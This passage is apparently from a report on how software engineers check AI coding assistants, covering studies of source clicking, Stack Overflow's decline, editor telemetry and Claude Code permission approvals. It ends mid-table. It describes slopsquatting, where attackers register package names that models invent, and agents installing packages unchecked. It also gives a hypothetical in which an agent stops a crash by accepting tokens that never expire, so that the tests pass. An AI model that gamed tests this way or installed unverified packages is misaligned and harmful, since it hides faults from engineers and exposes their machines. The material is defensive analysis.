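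The comparison with compilers is weaker when a crash has several possible repairs. A compiler translates code according to exact rules, while an agent may have to guess what the program is supposed to do. A good current agent would probably trace the missing expiry time to the code for password resets. It would then have to decide whether a reset link should last 15 minutes or a day, which the error output doesn't show. If it instead treated tokens without an expiry time as valid, the crash would stop and the existing tests might all pass. The engineer can object only if she knows that a program may fail in a different place from the fault, and asks which of the two the agent repaired.

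An engineer could learn to debug without debugging everything by hand. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students worked with AI code that contained deliberate bugs. Many said debugging and understanding code were the main things they learned, though these were their own impressions, not test results. If agents leave engineers with too few errors to learn from, teams could plant bugs for them to practice on.

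It is hard to tell how much error output engineers still read. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) recorded the screens of ten developers using Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but warns that an open window doesn't prove the developer is looking at it. Telemetry can show when engineers step in to debug, but not whether they understood the failure. A more direct test would be to show experienced engineers a crash and an agent's repair that stops the crash without fixing the fault, then count how many approve it. When 55 people had to write the repair for the misspelled method themselves in 2017, 47 would have failed that test.

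## Whether people open the sources behind an AI answer

An engineer who doubts an assistant's fix can look for a source that supports it. Many assistants now put links beside their answers, which should make this easier than searching, but people seldom click the links. How much that matters depends on how else people check the answers and whether the linked pages support them.

### Judging a technical source

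Suppose a forum answer tells an engineer working with login tokens to get the current time from Python's "utcnow" function. The function returns the time in UTC without attaching a time zone, and Python's developers have advised against using it since version 3.12 came out in 2023. An answer from 2012 predates that warning, but the engineer can see from its date that the advice may be old. If an AI assistant gives her the same advice, its reply looks as new as any other.

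CRAAP, a common checklist for evaluating sources, covers currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. Engineers also need to know whether a page applies to their version of the software, whether its maintainers wrote the page, and whether an independent source agrees. A generated answer hides some of the cues readers use to judge these things and imitates others.

| Cue | On a web page | In a generated answer |
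|---|---|---|
| Author | A name, a record of other posts, readers' votes and corrections | Hidden |
| Date | When the author wrote or last edited it | Hidden: every answer looks new |
| Software version | Often stated, especially in documentation | Kept if the engineer gives her version or asks; otherwise easy to miss |
| Official status | The address of the project's own site | Imitated: a guess can read like documentation |
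| Agreement | Separate pages by different people | Imitated: one smooth summary can cover sources that conflict |

The engineer can see most of these cues again by opening a link. Agreement between sources is the hardest to recover, because three tutorials that copied the same forum answer count as one source.

### How often people click

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 undergraduates ask nine chat systems questions such as why leaves change colour in the fall, then study each answer and judge its accuracy. The researchers did not mention links. The rates at which students hovered over and clicked on references were below 25% on every system and highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems whose references the researchers had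 rated as less accurate.

Twelve students are too few for a precise rate, and the systems date from July 2025. Click rates also miss students who read a website's name without moving the mouse. High satisfaction doesn't show that anyone accepted an error, since chat systems could probably answer most of these questions correctly. The low click rates are still notable because the students' task was to judge accuracy.

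Records of ordinary browsing show even less clicking. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed browsing in March 2025 by 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. The participants made 91,121 visits to Google search pages. About 18% of searches produced an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary at the top of the results.

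| What people did next | Visits with an AI summary | Visits without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of query than for others, so the summaries may not have caused all of these gaps. The gaps remained, though, after the researchers controlled for the wording of the query and for differences between people. The researchers had to recreate the search pages in April, so some summaries may have differed from what people saw. Even without a summary, people clicked a result on only 15% of visits. Many searched again or went elsewhere.

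A randomized experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) gives stronger evidence that the summaries themselves reduce clicks. Agarwal and Sen gave 1,065 people in the US a browser extension. For some, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of this group noticed no change or weren't sure.

On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose summaries the extension had hidden. People clicked no outside website in 72% of these searches when they saw the summaries and 54% when the summaries were hidden. The two groups made about the same number of searches and gave similar ratings for how easily they found information and how good it was. A third group, which the extension sent to Google's conversational AI Mode,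 clicked even less, but so many of them dropped out or evaded the redirection that the result is only suggestive.

PPC Land reports that the researchers revised the paper in June 2026, changing the drop in clicks from 38% to 39.8%. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen add that links inside the summaries drew only about 8% of all clicks. They also found that people who clicked through stayed on the websites for about as long with summaries as without them. This suggests that the summaries weren't mainly saving people from pointless visits, since the remaining visits should then have become longer.

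The experiment doesn't show how many errors people missed by clicking less, because the researchers didn't check whether the summaries were accurate. Someone who wants to know the year a film came out loses nothing by stopping at a correct summary.

### Habit or judgement

A low average rate of checking could be sensible if people skipped the easy questions and opened sources for the doubtful ones. *The Decision to Verify* tested for this pattern in 199 people, who each answered six factual questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the chatbot's six answers were wrong. A button opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded the pages people visited.

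Of the 199 participants, 82 opened websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 opened none. On any one question, about 55% of participants opened such a site. If each participant had decided independently on each question with that probability, only about six would have opened a site for all six questions (0.55⁶ × 199), and about two would have opened none. The 55% average therefore describes few participants, because most opened sites either for every question or for none.

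Participants who trusted chatbots less were more likely to look elsewhere, but whether the chatbot's answer was wrong made no detectable difference. Yet when asked how they had decided what to trust, 115 participants said they checked only under certain conditions, often when an answer sounded wrong, while 33 said they always checked. Many people seem to think they check more selectively than they do.

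The researchers conclude that checking depends mainly on the person, but the experiment may exaggerate this. All six questions were unfamiliar to most participants and carried the same small reward. Under the cost model, someone who thinks every answer is equally likely to be wrong should check all of them or none, so a participant's uniform behaviour could also come from making one judgement and applying it to all six questions. Participants were still more likely to open outside sites when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. An engineer's questions vary much more, from a forgotten function name to the code that decides who can log in, and the experiment can't show whether she would vary her checking accordingly.

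Its records also make the low click rates harder to interpret. The chatbot always gave links, but these made up only about 1% of the non-AI pages that participants visited. People who wanted to check ran their own searches, so a study that counted only clicks on citations would have missed nearly all of this checking. People probably check less in daily life than they did in the experiment, though, because participants had a search button in front of them and knew that the extension was recording their browsing.

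Running a separate search may be a better check than opening the cited sources. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), which compared AI search with ordinary search, reports only a 24–25% overlap between the 100 websites that OpenAI's search tool used most and Google's top 100. An engineer who searches for herself is therefore likely to see pages the assistant didn't use, although different websites can repeat the same mistake.

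### Whether the links support the answer

Early AI assistants often gave unhelpful links. In *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?*, Bifolco, Cassieri and colleagues (2025) asked Bing CoPilot and Google's Gemini for code in six programming languages, using tasks with known solutions on the web, and checked 1,520 links by hand. Depending on the language, 41–62% of Bing CoPilot's links were relevant and in the right language, compared with 24–56% of Gemini's. Others were dead, contained no code or were unrelated to the task. For example, requests for Python code returned 23 links to the stock photo site Getty Images.

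The researchers also looked for code on the linked pages that was similar enough to the generated code to be its likely source. In their results by language, Bing CoPilot linked to at least one page with such code for 115 of 175 requests, and Gemini did so for 11 of 173. When they asked Gemini for its sources, it often replied that it had written the code itself.

These results are dated, because the researchers did the work when ChatGPT still ran on GPT-3.5 and gave no links. They also examined where code came from, not whether it was correct. A page of official documentation can confirm that a function does what the assistant says without containing any similar code. But the researchers do explain how a link can mislead. Both assistants appeared to write the code first and find the links afterwards, so the links were more like suggestions for further reading than a record of where the code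 came from.

Newer systems usually search before they answer, and their sources look better. Ouyang and Narechania rated 1,517 references from the nine systems on the CRAAP criteria. References from ChatGPT and Claude averaged about 15.5 out of 20, while those from Hunyuan-TurboS, the lowest-scoring system, averaged 11.65. The questions were about subjects such as sport and geography, not code. The ratings also measure the quality of each source, and a reliable page can still fail to support the sentence it is attached to. The list of links may be incomplete too. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites research that distinguishes the pages a system appears to have visited from the ones it shows.

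An engineer who opens a link has to find the passage that makes the same claim as the answer and check that it applies to the software version she uses. Even then, the page can support only part of the answer. Suppose the assistant tells her to attach UTC to a token's expiry time and cites Python's official, current documentation. The page explains how to attach a time zone, but it doesn't show whether her tokens' expiry times are in UTC, because that depends on the code that creates them.

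### Engineers can run the code

The studies of whether people click on sources all concern general users, most of whom had little to lose from a wrong answer. Engineers know more about their subject and often have to deal with the consequences of an error, so they may check more. They can also test an answer by running the code, which someone asking a general factual question can't do.

Programmers seem to prefer running an AI's code to opening sources. In the accounts that O'Brien and colleagues collected from researchers who program, 52.8% described running the code and 19.4% described reading it. Only 8.9% mentioned consulting documentation, published work or other reference code. These figures are low estimates, because O'Brien and colleagues counted only the checks that people wrote down, and each person described a single task. Most participants worked at US universities, and people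 at software companies may check more strictly. Still, the order is probably similar for engineers, because running code is quick and reveals many mistakes.

Coding agents show a similar pattern. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) found that 238 of 380 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, involved documentation in some way. Agents consulted it before acting, but the researchers saw no step in which agents checked their results against it. They suggest this may be because agents run the tests instead.

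For engineers, a low click rate on sources matters most when mistakes produce no error, as with the fix that keeps expired tokens working. In at least one situation, running the code before checking it is dangerous.

### When the assistant recommends a package that doesn't exist

Programmers usually rely partly on packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published in public registries such as PyPI for Python. Suppose the engineer asks an assistant for a package that handles token expiry, and it recommends installing one with a plausible name that the model made up.

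If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails with a message that no matching package exists, and the engineer loses a minute. But an attacker may have registered it first, a practice known as slopsquatting. The attacker asks popular models many coding questions, collects the names of nonexistent packages they suggest, and publishes malicious packages under those names. When a model suggests one of those names to an engineer, her installation succeeds and the attacker's code can run on her machine. Registration is free, and neither PyPI nor npm, the main JavaScript registry, reviews first-time uploads. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, estimates that collecting names on this scale would cost about $1,160.

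Her best protection is to look the package up before installing it.

| Check | If nobody has registered the name | If an attacker has registered it |
|---|---|---|
| Run the install command | Fails | Succeeds, which is the attack |
| Look up the name on the registry's website | Not found | Found |
| Read the release history | Nothing to read | Often new, with few releases, but so are some honest packages |
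| Follow the link to the source code | No link | Missing, or leads to a project that doesn't mention this package |
| Look for the name in the documentation of a project she already trusts | Absent | Absent |

The last check is the strongest because the attacker controls the package's own page and can fill it with convincing text. She should also allow for legitimate packages whose install and import names differ. For example, Python code imports the image library OpenCV as "cv2", but the package to install is "opencv-python". *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) presents a detector that handles such cases, checks whether a package exists, and then looks for suspicious signs in its name and registry record.

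In April 2026, Churilov gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each to test how often they invent package names. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. In the corrected results from November 2026, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist at the time, and between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name. On the same questions, commercial models from 2024 had invented an average of 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and open models 21.7%, so the improvement has been almost entirely in the worst rates.

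These figures don't cover agents or assistants that look names up in the registry, a check that could prevent most such errors. The rate also depends on the request. Raj and Sahu tested models that run on a user's own computer and found rates of 0–10% on routine requests, but 40–73% on requests designed to bait them into inventing a name.

All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, and an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' products. More than half of the 104 differ from a real package's name by one character, so an engineer who glances at the registry could easily mistake one for the other.

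Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or roughly 1%. At least one of the 25 carried malware, and Churilov didn't inspect the contents of 22 of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

The cost model gives a rough idea of whether checking is worthwhile. If 3% of answers contain an invented package name and someone has registered 1% of those names, about three answers in 10,000 would point to a package registered under an invented name. Suppose a look-up takes one minute and exposes a malicious package nine times out of ten. If every registration were an attack, checking every answer would save time overall when a compromised machine meant losing more than about 62 hours of work. If only one in 25 were an attack, the threshold would be about 1,540 hours. Stolen passwords to a company's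 servers could cause that much lost work, but the engineer doesn't have to check every answer. She already knows most of the packages that assistants recommend, and looking up only the unfamiliar ones gives her nearly all the protection in a fraction of the time.

An AI agent that installs a package itself may remove the engineer's chance to check it first. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) found that AI coding assistants made any attempt to verify a package before installation in only 8 of 1,728 trials. Displaying a sign that the software was trustworthy made no measurable difference. An engineer who lets an agent install packages without approval needs an automatic check against the registry, because the code may already have run by the time she reads the log.

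## Where technical questions go now: search and forum traffic

An engineer who checks an AI answer on the web relies on pages other people wrote. Many of those pages are on Stack Overflow, where hardly anyone posts questions now. Studies of browsing records give conflicting results on whether people also search the web less.

### Counting new questions

Stack Overflow received about 207,000 new questions in March 2014, its busiest month. In September 2026, the latest complete month, it received 969, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). By October 24, it had received 808 that month and was on course for roughly 1,000.

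Other published figures often conflict. Most come from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for querying the site's database, which holds only questions that still exist. When a moderator or author deletes a question, the count for the month it was posted drops, so the count depends on when someone runs the query. PPC Land (2026) published results from early August, and KIberblick from late October.

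| Month | Count in early August 2026 | Count in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 207,204 | 207,169 |
| December 2024 | 17,938 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 3,314 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,076 | 1,705 |
| July 2026 | 1,442 | 1,175 |
| August 2026 | Incomplete | 1,019 |
| September 2026 | – | 969 |

Deletion probably explains why the July count shrank. *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, a programmer's blog post, gives an intermediate figure of 1,346. September's 969 may shrink in the same way. But deletion can't explain why the counts for December 2025 and June 2026 rose, and the cause is unclear. In August, PPC Land noted that questions had risen 34% between June and July. By October, the counts for the same two months showed a fall, so small monthly changes at this level mean little.

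For December 2025, Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gives 3,862 questions and Tangermann's *Stack Underflow* gives 3,607, both within the range in the table. Sherwood News gives 6,866, which is above that range. It might include questions that people later deleted, but this is a guess. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* gives "about 300" questions a month, but that report dates from the first days of January 2026 and counted a few days as a whole month. The total for January was 2,910.

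### How much of the fall AI caused

The decline began well before AI assistants. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Stack Overflow received 109,120 questions that month, 47% below its peak. The blog post attributes much of the decline to moderation. From 2014 the site removed duplicate and low-quality questions faster, and newcomers often had a question closed within minutes. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, got no response or received negative scores without explanation. In *Questions Humans Still Ask*, Poleg also lists the 2023 moderators' strike and later changes to the site's policy on AI content as causes.

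The earlier decline in Stack Overflow questions was much too slow to explain the later drop. Between 2020 and 2022, the number of questions fell by about 15% a year. If that rate had continued from November 2022, the site would have received about 58,000 questions in September 2026.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimated ChatGPT's early effect on Stack Overflow by comparing the site with four other forums. Two were for programmers, one in Russian and one in Chinese, and two were for mathematics. OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, and the free version was poor at advanced maths, so these forums gave some idea of how Stack Overflow would have fared without ChatGPT.

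The method, difference-in-differences, measures how much more one group changed than another. For example, if posts fell by 30% on Stack Overflow and by 10% on the other forums, the estimated effect would be about 22%, because 0.7 / 0.9 is 0.78. The researchers applied it to weekly posts, counting questions and answers, from January 2022 to May 2023. Before ChatGPT's release, activity on the five forums had moved similarly. In the six months afterwards, Stack Overflow's weekly posts dropped from around 60,000 to 40,000. Relative to the other forums, the fall averaged 15% over the period and reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. For questions alone, the average fall was 10%, which was not quite statistically significant.

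Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call the 25% fall a lower bound. Some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT anyway, and some mathematicians probably did too. If their use reduced posting on the comparison forums, the gap between those forums and Stack Overflow understates ChatGPT's effect. Any ChatGPT-generated answers posted on Stack Overflow would also hide part of the fall. The researchers could not extend the comparison to later years, because good models became available in Russia and China and models got better at maths.

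The 25% is a lower bound only if nothing else reduced posting on Stack Overflow during those months. The moderators' strike can't be responsible, since it began in June 2023, after the data end. The site's long decline probably doesn't explain the drop either, because the result held when the researchers allowed each forum its own trend. Posts also fell most for widely used programming languages such as Python and JavaScript, which were the most common in ChatGPT's training data. Unfriendly moderation would presumably have reduced posts about all languages equally.

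No comparable estimate exists for the years since, when most of the remaining questions disappeared. AI is the obvious main cause, but the decline may also have reinforced itself. Experienced users cut back on answering more than on asking, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that answering became less rewarding as fewer people visited. Engineers who are less likely to get an answer on the site have another reason to ask an AI assistant.

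### Common questions went first

Neha Sharma and Simin Li studied 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023. They counted a question as novel if its topic tags had never appeared together before. Knowledge at Wharton reports that after ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or about 10,700 a month, while novel questions rose by 3.9%, or about 1,700 a month. Within seven months, novel questions made up 40.9% of the total.

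This fits the idea that people took routine problems to ChatGPT and brought harder ones to other people. An unusual pair of tools is only a rough measure of difficulty, though, because a beginner's mistake can involve one. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no sign that the votes posts received had changed, so ChatGPT didn't seem to be replacing only the worst questions. The two findings are compatible, since a common question can be a good one.

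Stack Overflow later lost nearly all of its novel questions too. Sharma and Li's figures imply that the site received more than 40,000 of them a month in 2023, but by September 2026 it was receiving fewer than 1,000 questions of any kind. Better models can probably answer many of the novel questions. The rest may go unanswered or be asked elsewhere, such as in the forums that software projects run for their own users.

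### Whether people search less

Stack Overflow's counts cover people who post, but most engineers with a problem search for an existing answer. To see whether AI changes how much people search, researchers have used panels of volunteers who let a company record their browsing.

In *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) studied 2,041 people in a US desktop panel who adopted an AI chatbot between December 2022 and December 2023. They defined adoption as using a chatbot at least once in each of three consecutive weeks. Because people started at different times, the researchers could compare those who had started with those who hadn't yet. They also adjusted for visits to email, shopping and news sites, to avoid mistaking a week of heavier computer use for an effect of AI.

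People searched about as much as before for roughly five months, apart from a brief jump at the start. From the 20th week they made 7.1 fewer searches a week, a 21.7% fall from an average of 32.7, though the data are compatible with a fall of anywhere from about 1% to 43%. Searches containing a question word such as "how" or "why" fell by a third, but searches for just a website's name showed no clear drop. The researchers think people gradually learned which questions a chatbot could answer.

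Total browsing didn't clearly change, and visits to the 500 most popular sites did not fall, but visits to the smallest sites fell by 41.8%. There are about 4.5 million of these small sites, and together they receive a quarter of all traffic. The drop could matter for engineers because the only explanation of an obscure error may be on someone's personal blog. Visits to Stack Overflow fell by more than two thirds, but only 287 people in the sample used it regularly, and the result could be due to chance. Visits to Wikipedia and Reddit did not change significantly.

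Gholami and colleagues reached a different conclusion using data from the same company for 2019 to 2024. After people started using AI, their searching rose briefly, and the number of different websites they visited rose and stayed higher. The brief rise is consistent with Padilla and colleagues' results, which also showed a jump in the first three weeks. Padilla and colleagues attribute that jump largely to how they defined AI users, since anyone who uses a chatbot three weeks in a row must be active online. The two studies differ on what happened later, and they also cover different samples and periods.

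*Straight to the Product* (2026) found that shoppers ran about as many searches as usual on days when an AI had recommended a product to them. But the study compared those days with the same person's previous few weeks, so it could easily miss a habit that changes over months.

None of these studies examined engineers separately. Engineers' searching may have fallen more than average, since they took up AI early and ask many questions that it answers well. At Google, however, employees searched the company's own code about as often in mid-2024 as before ChatGPT.

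### Searches before and after a conversation

In *The New Shape of Search*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) examined how people combine AI and search, which search totals don't show. Members of a panel in the United States and Britain let software record the times of their AI prompts, searches and page visits. The researchers divided the records for February 2026 into sessions, ending a session after 30 minutes without activity. They then looked at when other web activity occurred relative to AI conversations and, in sessions without AI, relative to searches.

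| Other web activity in the session | Sessions with an assistant | Sessions with search but no assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 19.5% |
| Only before | 18.3% | 9.2% |
| Only after | 10.5% | 17.9% |
| Before and after, or in between | 37.1% | 53.5% |

People usually search first and read pages afterwards. When they used an assistant, they more often read pages first and then asked it questions. A search came before the first prompt in 33.8% of assistant sessions and after the last reply in 24.4%. Reading before asking was also more common in sessions that included coding or documentation sites, though there was less data for these. The main results recurred in March.

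Iannelli and Ai call this "recomposition" and deliberately don't say whether AI reduces searching. People may bring different tasks to an assistant than to a search engine, and comparing sessions can't show what they would have done without AI. AI hadn't simply replaced search in this panel, since 46% of assistant sessions included a search.

In about 52% of assistant sessions (the first two rows of the table combined), people opened no other web page after their first prompt. They can't have checked the answer online in that session, at least not in a browser the software recorded. But they didn't necessarily accept it blindly, since they may have been drafting an email, or have run the code, which leaves no trace in a browser. People who did visit other pages weren't necessarily checking the answer either. The researchers saw no text, so they couldn't tell whether a later search concerned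 the same problem.

The study has a large gap for engineers because its software did not record mobile apps or programs that connect to a model directly, which probably excludes most assistants built into code editors. The share of assistant sessions that involved no other web activity also varied a lot by country, at 50.9% in the United States and 20.7% in Britain. Iannelli and Ai, who work for the company Scrunch AI, treat the size of the panel as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't judge how representative it is.

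### A change of habit, not a measure of skill

Stack Overflow disputes claims that it is dead. In an October 2026 statement, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), its head of community argues that critics have mistaken a change in how people get knowledge for the disappearance of the knowledge itself. Developers may now read an answer in their code editor, but that answer may still come from a programmer's post on the site. The company also says that developers report visiting the site to verify AI answers.

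The company's reply is partly right, because about 24 million questions are still online and the monthly counts don't measure how many people read them. But the company also has a stake in the argument, because it earns money from its archive. Sherwood News reports that the company's annual revenue has roughly doubled since 2022, to $115 million. The reply is more convincing for software that existed when people were still posting than for a library that came out last year.

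The counts are almost no help in judging whether engineers are losing skill. An engineer who could phrase a good query in 2020 may still be able to, even if she now asks an assistant first. Posting was never a good measure of search skill, since skilled searchers often found an existing answer and didn't need to post. *From search to GenAI queries* (Ben-Zion, Michaeli and Finkelstein, 2026) uses search traffic as an indicator of how students look for information independently. It reports that Google searches and Wikipedia views for most physics topics fell between 2022 and 2025, with larger falls outside English-speaking regions. These figures also measure behavior rather than ability. But less searching means less practice, so skill may still fade.

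### Checking answers against a thinner record

Even an engineer who keeps all her skill may find an assistant's answers harder to check. Suppose a library in her login service changes how it handles expiry times, and an assistant tells her how to adapt her code. Ten years ago, she could probably have found a public thread about the same problem, perhaps with a comment warning that the fix stopped working in version 3. Today, most other engineers with that problem have asked their own assistants. KIberblick points out that their solutions stay in private chats, and that members of one team may ask the same question five times and get five slightly different answers.

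In the model, a missing thread makes a check slower and less likely to reveal an error. Suppose the engineer's check takes 15 minutes instead of 10 and catches 45% of errors instead of 60%. If catching an error saves 300 minutes, checking saves time overall only if the assistant is wrong more than 11% of the time (15 / (0.45 × 300)), up from 5.6%. She would be right to check less, and more errors would get through, even though her skill and care had not changed.

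The loss of public forum threads matters less where better sources exist. Engineers can still read the official documentation and the library's code, or run a test. Forum answers were also often poor. In a laboratory experiment, Android developers who had only Stack Overflow wrote much less secure code than those who had only the documentation. Public threads were most valuable for problems that no maintainer had written up, such as a conflict between particular versions of two libraries.

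Old threads are also becoming less useful as checks. They need people to add warnings when software changes, and it is unclear how many will stay to do it. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a study of 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors in which those with the highest reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study of seven related sites where committed regulars mostly stayed, but the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half on the sites whose questions AI answers best. Both patterns mean that fewer people will be correcting answers in a few years.

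An old Stack Overflow thread is not a fully independent check on an AI answer, because AI companies trained their models on the site. If an assistant learned a mistake from a popular answer, an engineer may find that same answer and take it as confirmation.

Fewer public discussions could also make assistants less reliable on new software. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that models will have less human-written material to learn from. So far, models have kept improving at programming even as the number of new questions fell sharply, and they can also read documentation and test code. Any problem will probably appear with new or obscure tools, where engineers also have the fewest sources to check answers against.

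KIberblick advises teams to write down any solution that took more than five minutes to get from an agent, and to ask questions about open-source software in public. Stack Overflow is testing a site where agents share solutions and verify one another's. The site could restore some of the public record, but agreement between agents is weaker evidence than agreement between people who worked separately, because different models can make the same mistakes. In Churilov's test, five models from four companies all invented the same 104 package names.

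## Records of how engineers supervise assistants at work

Browsing records miss most of what engineers do in their code editors and with coding agents. The companies that make these tools record much more of this activity, and JetBrains and Anthropic have published some of their telemetry. The published data covers months of real work but rarely shows whether the AI was right.

### Two years in the code editor

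JetBrains makes code editors such as IntelliJ IDEA and PyCharm, and an AI assistant that works inside them. For *Evolving with AI* (2026), Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues analysed 151.9 million actions that these editors logged on 800 devices from October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, to October 2024. Someone had used the assistant every month from April 2024 on 400 of the devices, and nobody had ever used it on the other 400. The researchers also surveyed 62 developers who used AI tools.

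| Action | Trend among AI users | Trend among non-users | Survey answers from AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 a month | +75 a month | Not asked |
| Deletions and undos | +102 | +7.6 | 43.5% edit their code more, 6.5% less |
| Debugging sessions started | No clear trend | −0.46 | Not asked |
| Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 | 37.1% use more outside code, 19.4% less |
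| Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 | 25.8% switch context more, 21.0% less |

By the end of the two years, the average AI user was typing about 13,500 more characters a month than at the start, while the average non-user was typing about 1,700 more.

Sergeyuk and colleagues conclude that AI changes developers' work in ways they don't notice. In *Understanding AI’s Impact on Developer Workflows* (2026), JetBrains stresses deletions, which rose steeply although half of those surveyed reported no change in how often they edited code. But far more people reported an increase than a decrease, in line with the logs. The survey and the logs disagree more clearly about switching, but the survey defined context switching as moving between tasks or thoughts, and an engineer can change windows many times during a single task. The researchers also recruited the 62 developers separately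 and couldn't match them to the anonymous logs, so they didn't compare anyone's answers with that person's own behaviour.

Debugging is the most relevant measure of whether engineers check less. AI users started the debugger about as often as before while typing much more, so they may have checked each line less, or each line may have contained fewer faults. Non-users started the debugger less often than before, so the assistant can't be the only reason people debug less, although some non-users may have been getting help from ChatGPT in a browser. The window counts are evidence against the idea that engineers with an assistant stop leaving the editor to look things up, but they don't show whether people went to the documentation, a colleague's message or a second chatbot.

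It is hard to say how much of any trend the assistant caused, because people who adopted it were more active to begin with. They also only had to have used it from April 2024 on, so some may have started after most of the two years had passed. The logs end before agents came into wide use.

### More freedom and more interruptions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask permission by default before each action, such as running a command. Users could turn on full auto-approval to let it work without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often people who signed up after mid-September 2025 used this setting. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

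Interruptions rose as well. Users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of its turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

The rise in auto-approval looks like complacency, in which people watch a machine less closely because it usually works. Anthropic suggests that experienced users have instead changed how they supervise, letting the agent run, monitoring it and stepping in when something goes wrong rather than approving every step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less favorable interpretation of the same data, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

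The extra interruptions are weaker evidence of monitoring than they seem. Users who approve each step can stop the agent by refusing, so they rarely need to interrupt it, while users on auto-approval can stop it only by interrupting. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each step and 21% when they don't, regardless of experience. Their overall interruption rate would then rise from 5% to 9% if they went from using auto-approval for 20% of turns to using it for 40%. Greater use of auto-approval could therefore explain the whole increase, even if nobody monitored the agent more closely. If the real gap between the two modes is smaller, something else must explain part of the increase, and closer monitoring is a reasonable explanation.

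Many interruptions had little to do with catching errors. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves.

But leaving an agent alone doesn't prove that an engineer is complacent either. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and the approval records don't show whether the engineer read the changes or ran the tests afterwards. Less supervision may also be sensible if the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. In the cost model, the chance of an error (p) fell, so fewer checks were worth making.

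The longest turns are more worrying. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, and few people are likely to watch an agent closely for that long. Users may rely on the agent to ask when it is unsure. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps if it asks at the right moments, but Anthropic says it may not. A user who assumes all is well because the agent hasn't asked a question could make an omission error.

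The experienced users were also unusual, because they had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 between mid-September and the report's publication in February. People who found the agent unreliable had probably stopped using it long before reaching that total, so the figures partly compare enthusiasts with everyone else.

### Approving 97% of prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company thinks many users approve by reflex, and cites the figure as a reason to have a second AI model screen the agent's actions instead.

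The 97% acceptance rate doesn't show how many requests people should have refused. Most of the agent's commands are probably harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them.

The approval rate covers only commands that triggered a prompt, and it is also unclear which way this skews the rate. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking. If those rules cover routine commands, the remaining prompts should involve more questionable commands than average, and a 97% approval rate would be more worrying. But a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Their users would probably have approved almost everything, so leaving them out lowers the rate.

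Anthropic reports that users refuse 3% of prompts but reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes before starting work. People may well read plans more carefully, but they can also reject a plan because they prefer another design, and they have no reason to refuse a command that lists the files in a folder.

Permission prompts also test only whether engineers check that a command is safe to run, not whether they check that the code is right. The engineer with the login tokens might approve every command and then test the fix thoroughly. They might also study every command and still not notice that the fix lets expired tokens keep working.

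Measuring over-reliance requires knowing which requests are dangerous. In a test reported by Anthropic, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was looking for. Only 143 refused the command, an over-reliance rate of 86%. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands.

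| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
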